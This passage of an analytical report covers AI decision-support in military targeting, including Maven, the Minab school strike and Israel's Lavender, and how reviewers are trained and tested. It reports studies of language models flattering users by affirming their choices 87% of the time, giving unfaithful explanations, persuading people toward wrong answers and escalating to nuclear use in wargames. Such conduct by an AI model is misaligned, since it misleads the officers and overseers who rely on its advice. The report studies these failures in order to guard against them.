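| Approval | Presents the request and passes on the decision | Whether the earlier checks took place |
| Assessment | Helps to evaluate the damage | What the weapon hit, and whether the record was wrong |

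Each check depends on the ones before it. If a file describes a naval building that has since become a school, the lawyer reviewing it will assess a strike on a naval building. Vetting, which tests the accuracy of the underlying intelligence, is the step most likely to catch that mistake. American doctrine makes vetting optional, according to The Decoder's *The US military used AI to pick thousands of targets*, a summary of a Los Angeles Times investigation. A former senior intelligence official told the newspaper that skipping it on the first day of a campaign would be unthinkable.

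These reviews can be quick. The Field Artillery Association's *XVIII Airborne Corps BAS-T Employment* reports that the corps showed it could review a sensitive target within two hours. That is enough time if the evidence is already in the file, but not if someone has to wait for a new satellite image.

### Twenty people instead of 2,000

Probasco's team interviewed people who had worked on Maven and watched one of the corps' development exercises in June 2023. She reports that the corps, using about 20 people, matched the performance of the American time-critical targeting cell in the 2003 Iraq war. That cell had more than 2,000 staff, and many regard it as the most efficient in US military history.

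A staff reduction on that scale is plausible for the clerical work. Without Maven, staff collected data, sought permission and matched munitions to targets by hand, and could make mistakes at each stage. But the comparison is about efficiency, which is also how the corps' commander judged the project, and it does not show that 20 people would catch as many wrong targets as 2,000. The exercises included filtering out unlawful targets, but the live firing was at practice targets, which are much easier to verify than buildings in a hostile country.

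Accuracy was a known weakness. In earlier tests, Maven identified objects correctly about 60 per cent of the time, compared with 84 per cent for analysts working with the corps. It did worse outside the deserts that dominated its training data. AFCEA's *18th Airborne Corps' 'Tricky' AI Journey* reports that the corps' deputy commander gave the system a "C". These judgments may be out of date, because developers were revising the software in 90-day cycles. Probasco describes how some soldiers noticed an algorithm getting worse as the weather changed and worked with the developers to improve it.

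Army leaders hoped that Maven would let firing units make 1,000 good decisions an hour, counting the targets they dismissed as well as those they chose. If 20 people did nothing else, they would have 72 seconds for each decision. If each decision took three minutes, the work would require 50 people working without pause, or 72 people working 70 per cent of the time. The software could reduce this load by deciding the easy cases itself, but it would then make most of the decisions.

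### Maven in the war against Iran

The Iran war began on 28 February 2026. *How Trump's Iran war was betrayed by AI* (O'Connor, 2026) reports that American and Israeli forces hit more than 1,000 targets with Maven's help in the first 24 hours, and 13,000 within a month.

Admiral Brad Cooper, the head of US Central Command, said that AI tools could turn processes that had taken hours or days "into seconds", but that people would always make the final decision to shoot. Kahn and colleagues describe a smaller gain, with information reaching senior commanders in minutes rather than hours or days. Neither account gives the time saved at each step, so it is unclear how much comes from finding records about a site faster, which takes no time away from the person reviewing them, and how much comes from shortening the review itself.

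The rate of strikes, a thousand targets in a day or one every 86 seconds, does not show how long reviews took either, because the United States had been compiling targets in Iran for decades and could have checked many of them before the war. Three people familiar with vetting told the Post that older targets may not have been rechecked, given the speed and scale of the operation. Planners had also added hundreds of locations in the weeks before the attack, and the military was bringing in more analysts to vet targets as conditions changed. Steven Feldstein, a former American official now at the Carnegie Endowment, told O'Connor that operators' time for review was "exceedingly small".

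### The school at Minab

On the first day of the war, a missile hit the Shajareh Tayyebeh elementary school in Minab, in southern Iran. O'Connor puts the toll at 156 civilians, including 120 children, and other counts are higher. The building had once belonged to a neighbouring Islamic Revolutionary Guard Corps naval base, but a fence had separated it from the base since at least 2016.

Officials told The New York Times (2026) that a preliminary military inquiry had found the United States responsible. Central Command had created the coordinates from outdated DIA data, which still labelled the school as a military target. Al-Monitor (2026) reported that Cooper told Congress the school was on an active cruise missile base. This could explain why the area was a target, but experts told the Post that being beside or even inside a base does not make a school a legitimate target.

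In July, about two dozen Democratic members of the U.S. Senate (2026) wrote to the Pentagon about press reports of further failures, which they treated as unconfirmed. According to those reports, an analyst noted as early as 2019 that the site seemed to have become a school, but entered the note in a tool that was not linked to the targeting database. Staff reportedly reviewed the site several more times without correcting the database.

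Cohen reports in *US military hasn't conducted standard review of intelligence tied to strike* that senior commanders bypassed warnings that intelligence on potential targets was badly out of date. Two of his sources said the commanders did so for "expediency". The New Arab's *US ignored intelligence warnings before deadly Minab school strike, report reveals* (2026) says the warnings appeared in the target-development platform.

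Much less is known about AI's role. The inquiry examined whether AI models or other software were to blame, but officials told The New York Times that human error was more likely. A former senior defence official told the Post he would be surprised if the site had not already been on a target list. Air Force Times reports that more than 120 House Democrats asked whether Maven had identified the school as a target. O'Connor lists over-reliance on AI among the causes given in media reports, but does not explain who relied on it or for what. The Pentagon had not released its findings by late November.

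| Claim | Evidence | Strength |
|---|---|---|
| An American missile hit the school | Preliminary inquiry, satellite images, video of a Tomahawk hitting the base next door | Strong |
| The target record was out of date | Several officials and others briefed on the inquiry | Strong, but the inquiry is unpublished |
| Commanders bypassed warnings | Unnamed sources who spoke to CNN | Plausible, but unconfirmed |
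| Maven selected the school | Its general role in the campaign | Unproven, and officials thought it unlikely |
| Reviewers relied too much on AI | Brief summaries of media reports | Unproven |

If CNN's sources are right, commanders ignored a correct warning from their software, so the case is not typical automation bias. They also relied too much on a database entry, but planners have made that mistake without AI. In 1999 an American air strike hit the Chinese embassy in Belgrade after the CIA supplied wrong data based on old maps and planners assumed that the agency had verified the site.

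AI may still have contributed indirectly, by making it practical to strike so many sites at once. But checking was still possible despite the speed. Rechecking 1,000 fixed targets at half an hour each would take 500 hours, or about three working days for 20 analysts, and the senators say the administration had spent weeks planning the war.

The military also seems to have learned slowly from the strike. Cohen's sources said Central Command had restricted access to the interviews with those involved, although the interviews could have helped officers who were still launching strikes. By early July nobody had ordered the usual third stage of damage assessment, in which analysts review all the relevant intelligence. An American official replied that the investigation had replaced that stage and took longer because the failures went back years.

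### Gospel and Lavender

Israel's Gospel system recommends buildings and other structures as targets, while Lavender marks people as suspected militants. The best-known claims about Lavender come from an April 2024 report in +972, an Israeli magazine, based on interviews with six unnamed intelligence officers. They said the system had marked as many as 37,000 Palestinians and was wrong in about 10 per cent of cases. They also said reviewers sometimes spent only about 20 seconds on a target, mainly to confirm that it was a man.

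The Israeli military denied using AI to identify militants. It described Lavender as a database for cross-referencing intelligence and said analysts had to examine each target independently. Gault (2026) writes in *AI Is Already 'Amplifying the Destruction' of War* that the military told journalists it had not vetted Lavender's lists thoroughly. That account came from individual officers, not from the military as an institution.

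Kahn and colleagues judge that the claim that reviews lasted seconds was probably wrong, citing a later investigation by Elizabeth Dwoskin in the Washington Post (2024). They think the use of Lavender reflected the confidence levels commanders were willing to accept under Israel's rules of engagement.

Both explanations could be partly true. A commander who accepts weaker evidence gets a longer list, and reviewers then have less time for each name. If the officers' figures were right, a list of 37,000 people with a 10 per cent error rate would include about 3,700 whom Lavender had marked wrongly. That error rate depends on whom the army counts as a militant, which people decide before the software runs.

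### How thresholds and quotas affect review

Software that scores possible targets needs a threshold, the minimum score at which it nominates one. The next table uses the earlier invented example of 1,000 vehicles, 20 of them rocket launchers. Only the threshold changes between rows, while the software's ability to tell launchers from other vehicles stays the same. As before, a careful reviewer rejects four in five of the wrong nominations, and each review takes three minutes.

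| Threshold | Launchers nominated | Other vehicles nominated | Total review time | Wrong targets approved |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Strict | 12 | 1 | 39 minutes | 0.2 on average |
| Medium | 18 | 20 | 1 hour 54 minutes | 4 |
| Loose | 20 | 98 | 5 hours 54 minutes | 20 |

Moving from the strict threshold to the loose one finds eight more launchers but adds about 20 wrongful strikes, because the reviewer is as careful as before but has far more errors to catch. If the cell had only two hours, the loose threshold would also leave about one minute for each nomination, so the reviewer would probably catch a smaller share of the errors. Laurent Gisel of the International Committee of the Red Cross told Gault that people tend to trust systems more when they are tired, stressed or in a hurry, as soldiers often are.

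A quota can force even excellent software to make errors. If a commander demands 100 nominations from an area with 20 launchers, at least 80 will be wrong. Nominating targets at a constant pace has a similar effect as real targets run out. According to a report cited by O'Connor, Cooper told Washington in July that the list of targets in Iran "had been mostly exhausted". A targeting cell that kept nominating at the same rate after that would have to accept weaker evidence or less important targets. No public evidence shows that Central Command did this.

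Feldstein argues that leaders have confused the speed and scale of strikes with military victory. Targets struck are easy to count, so the count can become the measure of success even if the strikes achieve little. In that case, a reviewer who rejects a proposed target appears to be holding up the campaign.

The data can also reinforce a cell's assumptions. In *Target Practice*, Lindsay (2017) draws on his service with an American special operations task force in western Iraq in 2007 and 2008. He found that its targeting process strengthened the unit's narrow view of Anbar province's politics rather than clarifying them. Software that learned from a cell's past strikes could make this worse if the cell had recorded everyone it hit as an enemy.

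### Can the same software protect civilians?

International humanitarian law (IHL), the law of armed conflict, requires attackers to do everything feasible to verify that a target is military. Human Rights Watch's *Iran* (2026) argues that the attackers' use of outdated intelligence at Minab showed that they had not taken all feasible precautions.

Some scholars warn that decision-support systems can turn operators into passive recipients of a machine's output. A person would still sign each approval, but might not exercise the judgment that the law expects. Kahn and colleagues cite several scholars for this warning, including Jessica Dorsey and Marta Bo, who published a legal analysis of targeting software in 2025. Kahn and colleagues reply that the fault would usually lie with the operator, not the software. They make an exception where procedures tell operators to follow recommendations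 without critical thought, and cite Dorsey and Bo on this point too.

That exception could cover many cases. An order to clear 118 nominations in two hours would have much the same effect as an instruction to trust the software. Faster tools also weaken the excuse that there was no time to check. If Maven saves a cell hours of clerical work, the cell can verify more, unless commanders use all the saved time to strike more targets.

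Software could do some of the verification too. Albergotti argues that AI would have been unlikely to miss the school, because a closer look at satellite images or a simple internet search could have revealed it. The school also appeared in Iranian business listings. The Decoder describes a proposal to compare targets automatically with services such as Google Maps and send anomalies to a person. If the comparison flagged 2 per cent of 1,000 targets, analysts would have 20 to examine and could spend an hour on each.

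But at Minab an analyst had reportedly spotted the change in 2019, and commanders had reportedly bypassed warnings about old intelligence before the strike. They might have bypassed another alert too. A better design would block a nomination with an outdated record until an analyst had verified the record again. A commander could still override the block in an emergency, but would have to log a reason.

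Larry Lewis, a former adviser to the US government on reducing civilian harm, told O'Connor that militaries rarely ask for such features and so don't get them. He thinks the biggest risk is that nobody checks the results afterwards. Congress had created a Pentagon office to prevent accidental attacks on civilians, but Defense Secretary Pete Hegseth cut it back sharply, according to Michigan Public (2026). *'Have You Investigated Those Claims' of Civilians Killed by US in Iran?* quotes Cooper as telling senators that the use of 13,629 munitions had led to one active civilian casualty investigation.

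Britain may have the same problem. In its 2025 defence review, it promised a "digital targeting web" to connect sensors, commanders and weapons by 2027. *Autonomous military targeting* (Overton, 2026) raises concerns about human control and civilian casualties under the Ministry of Defence's plans, and criticises the ministry for failing to record civilian harm. Without those records, the ministry could measure how much faster its targeting had become, but not whether it was killing more civilians by mistake.

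## What changes when the adviser is a language model?

Software that recognises rocket launchers in drone footage gives a reviewer a label and a score. A language model, a program trained on huge amounts of text to generate new text, can also draft the plan for an attack, give reasons for it and answer questions about it. It can help with much more of a staff's work, but its output is harder to check.

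### From a score to an argument

A targeting cell can test a classifier by comparing its labels with what the objects turned out to be. A plan written by a language model may contain dozens of claims about distances, weather and enemy positions, and one false claim can ruin an otherwise sound plan. It may also be hard to spot because, as Kahn and colleagues note, AI errors now often look plausible.

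A language model's stated reasons can make a plan more convincing without making it better. According to *When Helpfulness Overrides Causal Caution* (2026), fluent explanations give a language model's advice more credibility than older automated advice had. But the explanation is also generated text, and it might not describe how the model reached its answer. *Language models judge war differently when tested for alignment* (2026) cites research on such "unfaithful" explanations. For example, a model might propose a route because plans in its training data often used similar ones, then justify it by fuel consumption. A reviewer who found the fuel figures correct would still not know why the model chose the route.

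A language model's answer can also change when the facts do not. *The Nuclear Decision-Making Benchmark* (2026) cites work in which rewording a simulated crisis, or running the same prompt again, changed models' decisions. A reviewer can therefore ask several times and treat different answers as a warning. Getting the same answer each time doesn't show that it is right, because the model may be repeating a mistake.

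Some models work as agents, carrying out a series of steps with other software before anyone looks at the result. An early mistake can spoil everything that follows. If each of ten steps is independently right 98 per cent of the time, the whole chain is right only 82 per cent of the time.

### The Air Force's planning experiments

Since April 2025 the US Air Force has tested AI planning tools in DASH (Decision Advantage Sprint for Human-Machine Teaming), a series of two-week experiments in Las Vegas. A squadron of the 505th Command and Control Wing hosts the experiments. Software teams, mostly from companies, build tools and revise them with battle managers, who direct aircraft and other forces during a battle. The published accounts do not identify which tools contained language models, although the organisers watched for hallucinations, the false statements that such models sometimes generate.

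| Experiment | Task | People alone | Result with AI |
|---|---|---|---|
| April 2025 | Decide which actions against a target are possible and permitted | Baseline run with existing tools | Decisions seven times faster, three times as many valid solutions |
| July 2025 | Match a weapon to a target | 3 options in about 16 minutes | 10 options in about 8 seconds, some unusable |
| September 2025 | Plan a full course of action | About 19 minutes, 48% usable | Under a minute, 97% usable for the best tool |
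| May 2026 | All three tasks in sequence | 50 to 60 minutes for one assignment | Five or six assignments in that time, by one captain's account |

*Air Force DASH sprint pioneers human-machine teaming for faster battle management decisions* (Henley, 2025) describes the first experiment, in which battle managers worked through a combat scenario with their existing tools and then a similar one with the new software. The software made about as many errors as people did. Because the battle managers always used the software second, some of the improvement may have come from practice.

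Accounts of the second experiment differ on the size of the speed gain. The times in the table, which a general gave in The War Zone's *Air Force AI Targeting Tests Show Promise, Despite Hallucinations*, imply a 120-fold gain. Colonel John Ohlund, who directs the programme, puts it at 16-fold in DefenseScoop's *AI tools accelerated battle management decisions during latest Air Force DASH wargame*. He also says that two companies' tools each produced more than 6,000 solutions to about 20 problems in an hour, or about 300 per problem, and that about 70 per cent of one company's recommendations were valid.

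At that rate, 90 of every 300 options would be unusable, and a battle manager who spent a minute on each option would need five hours to find them all. In practice people would read only the top of the list, so the share of usable options there matters more than the overall share. The published figures do not include the share for the top of the list.

The third experiment had the most impressive result. Henley's *Human-machine teaming in battle management* reports that 97 per cent of the best tool's plans were "viable and tactically valid", against 48 per cent of people's plans. According to Breaking Defense's *Air Force says AI tools outperform human planners in ‘battle management’ experiment* (2026), the organisers deliberately put the human participants under stress and gave them an hour to solve unfamiliar problems involving land, sea, air, space and cyberspace. Most participants knew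 mainly air operations, and one was an enlisted airman with two years' training and no experience of electronic warfare.

People and software received the same briefing of about 20 pages, and the people often forgot or misremembered it. The company behind the best tool had reformatted the spreadsheets and translated the written material so its software could use them.

The comparison is therefore between the best of several well-prepared tools and people working outside their field. It is good evidence that software can help an overloaded staff with an unfamiliar problem, but poor evidence that software plans better than specialists. Experts can do far better than models on other tasks. In *EuroExec* (2026), a test of 413 questions about executive decisions, experts solved more than 90 per cent and the best models solved about half.

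Even a tool that produces usable plans 97 per cent of the time needs checking, because a batch of 20 plans would have a 46 per cent chance of including at least one unusable plan. The experiment compared software alone with people alone, so it does not show whether battle managers could catch the unusable plans without rejecting too many usable ones.

In May 2026 the Air Force linked tools from different companies, so that one tool's output became the next one's input. Henley's *Space Force Integrates with Air Force in AI Sprint* quotes the captain whose team completed five or six assignments in the time it had needed for one, or about ten minutes each. The data analysis was still under way when DefenseScoop's *Air Force, Space Force combine multiple AI tools* appeared. A later experiment also compared runs with and without AI, but Henley's *DAF accelerates joint C2 with AI, Space Force integration*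 gives no figures for usable plans.

Plans that draw on several services are also harder to review. After the second experiment, a staff sergeant told DefenseScoop that he lacked the training to make full use of other services' systems, though the exercise had made him think of using satellites. Software could offer him options he would never have considered, but he would have trouble recognizing one that could not work.

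### How do models compare with experts in wargames?

Wargames usually test larger decisions, such as whether a government should escalate a crisis. In the best-known comparison with experts, Lamparth and colleagues (2024) gave models and national-security specialists the same simulated confrontation between the United States and China. According to *AI Arms and Influence* (Payne, 2026), the models were significantly more aggressive than the specialists, and the framing of the scenario strongly affected their choices.

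In another 2024 study, Rivera and colleagues had five models, including GPT-4 and Claude 2, act for eight countries over 14 simulated days. All the models escalated at first, sometimes suddenly, but *AI Researchers Must Help Lead Arms Control to Mitigate Military AI Risks* (2026) points out that peaceful actions were more common overall. *Managing Escalation in Off-the-Shelf Large Language Models* (2025) found that simple user interventions reduced escalation, so some of the aggression came from how researchers set up the game.

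Newer models are still not reliably cautious. *Don't Want Your LLM to Recommend Nuclear Strike?* (2026) reports that Payne ran GPT-5.2, Claude Sonnet 4 and Gemini 3 Flash through more than 300 turns of simulated nuclear crises, and that all three readily crossed nuclear thresholds. Researchers would need to have officers play the same games to know whether people would have shown more restraint.

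*WARBENCH* (2026), a benchmark of military decisions, is more relevant to a targeting cell. Models did best in open or desert terrain and in conventional wars between states, and worse in cities and where it was hard to tell who was a combatant. In 71 scenarios where one side was far stronger, they frequently abandoned military doctrine. A campaign in a city against a much weaker enemy would combine several of the conditions in which models did poorly.

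These studies mostly tested models as decision-makers. An aggressive adviser does harm only if officers follow its advice, which is a good reason to include human decision-makers in the games, as *Managing Escalation* recommends.

### Does a persuasive adviser make the reviewer less independent?

Models can now persuade people more effectively than skilled humans can, at least in writing. *AI out-persuades expert humans in text-based dialogue* (Hackenburg, Wagner and colleagues, 2026) reports a study in which models and people tried to change British participants' views on public policy. The models shifted opinions by 4.6 percentage points more than elite debaters did.

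The models' advantage seems to have come from how much they wrote. They averaged 294 words a message and replied almost at once, while debaters averaged 54 words and took about 95 seconds. When the researchers limited a model to human length and speed, it did no better than debaters who had received extra coaching. The number of factual claims predicted persuasion better than the number of accurate claims, and participants could barely tell when a partner's claims were false. Most of the effect had faded five to ten months later, but that is too late to help a reviewer who decides within minutes.

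*Do People Trust AI Assistants Even When They Are Consistently Wrong?* (Jones, Wong and colleagues, 2026) used a task closer to a reviewer's. People answered 30 questions on science, logic and probability, then discussed five of them with an adviser and answered again. In the first experiment, 123 students talked to GPT-4.5, which had instructions to argue for an assigned answer whether or not it was correct. After each conversation, the students learned the correct answer.

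The last conversation was about a question the student had been unsure of, and the model always disagreed with the student's first answer. If the model had been right in all four earlier conversations, 95 per cent of students adopted its answer. If it had been wrong in all four, 61 per cent still did, compared with about 40 per cent expected by chance. The model was no more persuasive when its answer was correct.

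Across the experiments, people accepted an always-right adviser's position more often than an always-wrong one's only when they had feedback on the correct answers. With feedback, they accepted the right adviser's position 67 per cent of the time and the wrong one's 21 per cent of the time. Without it, the figures were 38 and 48 per cent. Reviewers in a targeting cell seldom learn what a rejected vehicle was, so they would often be working without feedback. They might resist bad advice better than students, because they know their subject and a planning tool is not instructed to mislead them. But their expertise would help less with a plan that relies on another service's weapons.

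*People prefer AI to human advice in multi-turn conversations* (Maier, Wong and colleagues, 2026) reports an experiment in which people divided a possible £97 prize between themselves and a charity. Some first talked to ChatGPT-5.5, some to another person and some to nobody. People rated the model as much more trustworthy than the human advisers, but average donations did not differ significantly. A choice about one's own money has no correct answer, so people may have had less reason to defer than they would on a question of fact.

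The same experiment revealed a different threat to independence, because the model apparently adapted its advice to the person asking. It affirmed what the user wanted to do in 87 per cent of conversations, while human advisers did so in 47 per cent. When the researchers asked the model directly how to divide the money, it gave everything to charity all 20 times. When it suggested an amount in conversation, the average was about £37.

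An adviser that agrees too easily is of little use as a second opinion. Suppose an officer and an adviser are each right 80 per cent of the time on yes-or-no questions. If they judge independently and agree, the chance they are right rises to 94 per cent. If the adviser repeats the officer's view, the chance stays at 80 per cent, though the officer may feel just as sure. The officer should therefore ask the model for its assessment before revealing their own.

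### Keeping the reviewer effective

Designers can have a model link each claim to a source so that the reviewer can check it. *Offline Language-Based Support System for Tactical Decision-Making in Air Combat Operations* (Dantas, 2026) describes a tool that finds passages in military manuals and uses them to answer pilots' questions. Three Brazilian fighter pilots gave its answers average ratings between 4.0 and 4.4 out of 5, depending on the language model used. The main weakness was the relevance of the passages it found.

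*Human Decision-Making with Persuasive and Narrative LLM Explanations* (2026) notes that citing experts can make people less suspicious of AI, so a link to a genuine but irrelevant passage could do harm. A link is also only as reliable as the record it leads to. At Minab, it would have led to a database entry that still listed the school as a military target. Each link should therefore show the date of the evidence and open at the exact passage.

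A second program can act as a critic and check the plan for faults. *When Helpfulness Overrides Causal Caution* proposes an audit by several agents. The benefit depends on whether the critic makes different mistakes from the planner. If ten plans in 100 are faulty and the critic catches seven, three get through. If both programs use the same model and the critic catches only two, eight get through, and the reviewer may trust them more because they passed a check.

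Ordinary software can find some faults without a language model. In the second Air Force experiment, software matched infrared-guided weapons to targets without allowing for cloud. An ordinary program could reject such a match by comparing the weapon's requirements with the forecast. It is also sensible to use ordinary software for distances and fuel, since a US Army War College experiment described by Military Strategy Magazine found that language models were unreliable at computation and geospatial reasoning.

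For agents, it matters most when a person must approve their work. An officer who sees only the finished plan has to untangle many earlier choices, while one who must approve every step will soon stop reading. It makes more sense to let the agent do reversible work freely and stop it before anything that people cannot undo, such as a strike.

| Step | Can people undo it? | Approval |
|---|---|---|
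| Search reports and draft a plan | Yes | None, but the system keeps a record |
| Reserve aircraft and fuel | Usually, at some cost | Staff officer |
| Send a drone to look at the target | No, because the enemy may notice it | Mission commander |
| Send the strike order | Only until the weapon is beyond recall | Strike commander, with current evidence |

Approval should apply only to the version the officer saw. If the agent changes the target, weapon or timing afterwards, it should need new approval. The agent's access rights should enforce this, since a model may fail to follow a written instruction to wait.

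### What have military users tested?

The Air Force experiments with serving personnel tested speed, the number of options and, in some cases, whether those options were valid. Staff colleges and units have tried language models in other parts of planning. At the US Marine Corps' staff college, students used a model more for the early analysis of a mission than for later steps, according to War on the Rocks. *Accelerating Decision-Making* (Small Wars Journal, 2026) describes an experiment at the US Army's staff college that used models to help staff wargame possible plans.

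A brigade described by the Modern War Institute used AI to question its plan, for example by asking what would happen to supporting fire if the main attack broke through 30 minutes early. AI had only a minor role while officers developed courses of action. This arrangement has much the same advantage as making a reviewer answer before seeing the software's advice, but the brigade did not test it in a controlled experiment.

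None of these accounts measures how often military reviewers catch a language model's mistakes, or whether source links, critics or approval points help them catch more. The West Point cadets received a single identification from an algorithm, with no conversation or written argument, so their low rate of following wrong advice may not carry over to language models.

Summaries are already getting longer. In an Army training experiment reported by Small Wars Journal, intelligence and executive summaries that had rarely exceeded three pages averaged 20 when written with a language model. At two minutes a page, an officer would need 40 minutes instead of six to read one, plus time to check its claims.

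## How are operators trained and the human-machine combination tested?

An army can measure how often its reviewers catch a machine's mistakes by testing the people and the software together. By the final test, however, the programme has usually settled the number of reviewers, the screen layout and the length of the training course, and changing any of these is expensive. Human-system integration is supposed to use evidence to make these decisions earlier.

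### From task analysis to operational test

The Pentagon's policy on human-system integration is DoD Instruction 5000.95, according to the Department of War. A broader directive on buying equipment calls for this work to begin early in a programme's life. Two military standards give the detail. MIL-STD-46855A, from 2011, sets out the analysis that developers must do. It was last revalidated in December 2020, according to Document Center's catalogue entry, *Human Engineering Requirements for Military Systems, Equipment, and Facilities* (2011). MIL-STD-1472 gives criteria for the design itself, and Intertek Inform's *MIL-STD-1472 Revision H* (2020) lists that revision as current.

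Under *MIL-STD-46855A*, developers list everything the system has to do and decide which functions to give to people, hardware or software. They break each human function into tasks, then determine how critical each task is, how well people must perform it and in what conditions. They quantify these requirements where possible. They also identify any gap between what the job demands and what the system's intended users can do.

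One such function in the targeting cell is checking a nominated vehicle. Its tasks include finding the vehicle in the footage, identifying it and looking for civilians nearby. If the analysis allows three minutes per check, 60 nominations an hour require five reviewers, as calculated earlier. If a prototype trial then shows that soldiers need five minutes, the cell needs eight reviewers, and staffing those posts around the clock takes 34 people instead of 21. A programme that learns this early can add posts, simplify the task or have the software send fewer nominations. If it learns this only in the final test, the easiest response is to tell reviewers to work faster.

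Contractors do much of the operator training and human-machine testing. SAE's *Standard Practice for Human Systems Integration* (2023) lists their duties as numbered requirements, which a buyer can tailor to each programme. Tailoring is sensible, but it also makes it easy to drop the tests when a programme is short of money.

Britain's rules are in JSP 936, the Ministry of Defence's *Dependable Artificial Intelligence (AI) in Defence* (2024). Projects "must" analyse how to divide functions between people and AI in every mode, and "must" involve users in testing, including after software updates. They "should" also plan for changes in staff numbers and skills, but this is not compulsory. JSP 936 makes an existing human-factors process compulsory for military equipment, but notes that the guidance for that process does not specifically address AI.

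Developmental tests look for faults while developers are still working on the system. Operational tests then examine whether it works in realistic conditions. The Department of Defense's *DoD Manual 5000.101* (2024) covers operational tests of AI-enabled and autonomous systems. Testers must evaluate the software together with its operators, and the measures include usability, accuracy and response time. Testers also need test data that the developers have never seen. The manual does not apply to generative AI, so it offers no procedure for testing the language models that now help draft plans.

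Testing the software alone would miss how much the results depend on the way a person works with it. Singh (2025) compared several ways of combining a person with an AI that looks for roadside bombs. Changing only the way they were combined altered the results significantly, although the technical performance stayed the same.

### Turning "calibrated trust" into a requirement

"Operators shall have calibrated trust" is a reasonable aim, but a tester cannot pass or fail a system on it. The *Human-Machine Teaming Systems Engineering Guide* (McDermott, Dominguez and colleagues, 2018), written for MITRE, offers a method for making such aims specific. MITRE runs research centres for the US government.

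Designers begin by interviewing at least three to five experienced people in each role, for about 90 minutes each. They ask, for example, under what conditions the current system tends to give unreliable information. They then sort the answers into ten themes, including calibrated trust, and turn them into user stories, which describe what a user wants and why, or formal requirements.

One of the guide's examples is a targeting system that is 98 per cent accurate in dry weather but 93 per cent accurate in rain, because it misses more targets. An operator who knew only that accuracy was lower might reject more nominations, when the right response is to search the footage for what the software missed. The next table applies the method to this example, with invented wording and figures.

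| Step | Result |
|---|---|
| Aim | Operators' trust matches the system's reliability |
| User story | As a reviewer, I want to know when rain makes the software miss targets, so that I can search the footage myself |
| Display requirement | The system shall show its tested accuracy in the current weather and which kind of mistake is more common |
| Performance requirement | In rain, analysts shall find at least 80% of the launchers that the software misses |

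Most of the guide's own requirements for calibrated trust are like the display requirement. They cover information about reliability, sources, assumptions and the age of data, which a tester can check by looking at the screen. Only the performance requirement tests what operators do, which matters because an operator might see the warning about rain and carry on as before.

The guide also includes a method for evaluating a finished design, which the researchers tried on a prototype for managing uncrewed vehicles. They had planned to use a questionnaire, but people's answers got shorter and less useful as they went on, so the researchers recommend interviews. The trial showed that a vehicle with a failed sensor would continue its mission until the operator noticed.

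### Measuring trust among 114 soldiers

The US Army has tried to measure trust in weapons more directly. In 2023 the Pentagon set up a centre for measuring calibrated trust, and an Army laboratory in New Jersey took on the work on armed systems. *Trust in AI and Autonomous Systems* (Mezzacappa, Cheng and colleagues, 2025) describes six events with a total of 114 soldiers, most of them infantry.

| Event | Soldiers | What they did |
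|---|---|---|
| Table-top exercise | 13 | Planned attacks without robots, then with the armed robots and drones projected for 2030 and 2040 |
| Drone demonstration | 10 | Handled four drone systems, watched live fire and heard explanations of failures |
| Virtual environment | 26 | Used a simulated armed drone and an armed four-legged robot |
| Mock combat | 18 | Trained on new systems and used them over three weeks |
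| Integration exercise | 23 | Used a four-legged robot and AI planning software with a platoon |
| Live fire | 24 | Dropped training rounds from drones or practised with an armed robot |

Existing questionnaires about trust in automation were too general for combat, so the researchers wrote their own questionnaire with advice from West Point. It asked soldiers to compare the AI with a "battle buddy" at jobs such as staying concealed, giving covering fire and avoiding attacks on their own side. In several events, soldiers answered it before and after using the equipment. The researchers also held group discussions, fitted soldiers with audio recorders and body cameras, and followed one unit for a month.

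The main published result is that the questionnaire may not clearly measure trust. The researchers ran a factor analysis, which groups questions whose answers tend to rise and fall together, on data from 67 soldiers at three events. It produced four groups, three of which concerned, respectively, whether the device worked and followed the plan, whether it was dangerous, and how it compared with a soldier. The fourth made little sense because questions that expressed trust counted negatively toward it. The researchers suspect that some questions were confusing or asked two things at once. The sample is also small for this kind of analysis, so other soldiers' answers might not produce the same groups.

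They do not report how much the soldiers trusted the weapons because they were still analysing the data. Even a better questionnaire would not measure whether the trust was justified, since a score of four out of five could be right for one drone and dangerously high for another.

The live-fire event came closest to testing this. The researchers split the soldiers into three groups whose drones performed with different levels of success, to see whether trust followed performance. The event ended when all three drones had broken. The armed robot also malfunctioned, and only four of its six soldiers completed a round of practice. Researchers could repeat the event with working equipment and compare each group's willingness to use the drone with how often the drone hit the target. The body-camera footage may also show whether an operator checked the video before releasing a round.

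Aircraft testers have long used rating scales such as the Bedford scale, on which pilots grade their workload, but Defense Acquisition Magazine (2025) reports that nobody has yet developed one specifically for aircraft with AI.

### Training for mistakes and disagreements

Operators who have only seen a system work correctly have little reason to check it. In a 2008 experiment by Bahner, Hüper and Manzey, 24 people ran a simulated industrial process with an aid that diagnosed faults. Those who had experienced the aid's failures during training later checked its advice more thoroughly, although the training did not eliminate their complacency. The experiment is too small to show how many wrong decisions such training would prevent in a weapon system.

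The failures used in training have to resemble real ones. If the software's errors in service occur mainly under trees, a targeting course that places them there can teach trainees when to look harder, whereas random errors may teach them only to distrust the software in general. The frequency of errors matters too, because people find more errors when they expect many. A course could begin with frequent errors and immediate feedback, then reduce the errors to a realistic rate before assessing anyone. The Ministry of Defence considers it essential that training include unusual cases that stress the human-machine team and force it to use its backup methods. The Patriot crews of 2003 had little such practice with false alarms.

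To use those backup methods, analysts also need practice without the machine. A cell could have each analyst spend one shift in ten searching raw footage, and give everyone the same kind of unaided test every three months. Nobody knows how much practice is enough, so the test results should determine the schedule. An analyst whose scores fall needs more unaided shifts, even though these slow the cell down.

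Crews also need a procedure for disagreement. On the Vincennes, the crew acted on spoken reports that the aircraft was descending, although their consoles showed it climbing. A simple rule might require anyone whose display conflicts with a spoken report to read the displayed value aloud, and require the crew to hold fire until someone has checked the value or a set time has run out. The crew must know in advance what happens when the time runs out, since there may be no time to discuss it.

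In a targeting cell, two reviewers could judge each nomination separately, with either able to block it. If each misses 20 per cent of wrong nominations and their mistakes are independent, only 4 per cent get past both. But if each also rejects 5 per cent of real targets, the pair rejects almost 10 per cent. The second reviewer helps less if both see the same poor image. A third person could settle disagreements, but should look at the evidence before hearing either opinion.

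Supervisors should assess how reviewers reach their decisions, as well as the results. If the software is right 95 per cent of the time, a reviewer who approves everything without looking will be right just as often. Punishing only wrongful strikes would also teach reviewers to refuse doubtful targets, because a refusal seldom has visible consequences. Supervisors could instead sample decisions at random, including ones that turned out well, and check whether the reviewer opened the footage, noticed its age and gave a reason that the evidence supports. These checks could also become a formality unless supervisors examine the footage themselves.

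The Department of Defense directive on autonomous weapons requires the services to certify that operators have been trained in a system's capabilities and in how to exercise appropriate judgment, but it does not specify a pass mark. A certificate based on attendance would show much less than one based on a test that includes cases where the system is known to err.

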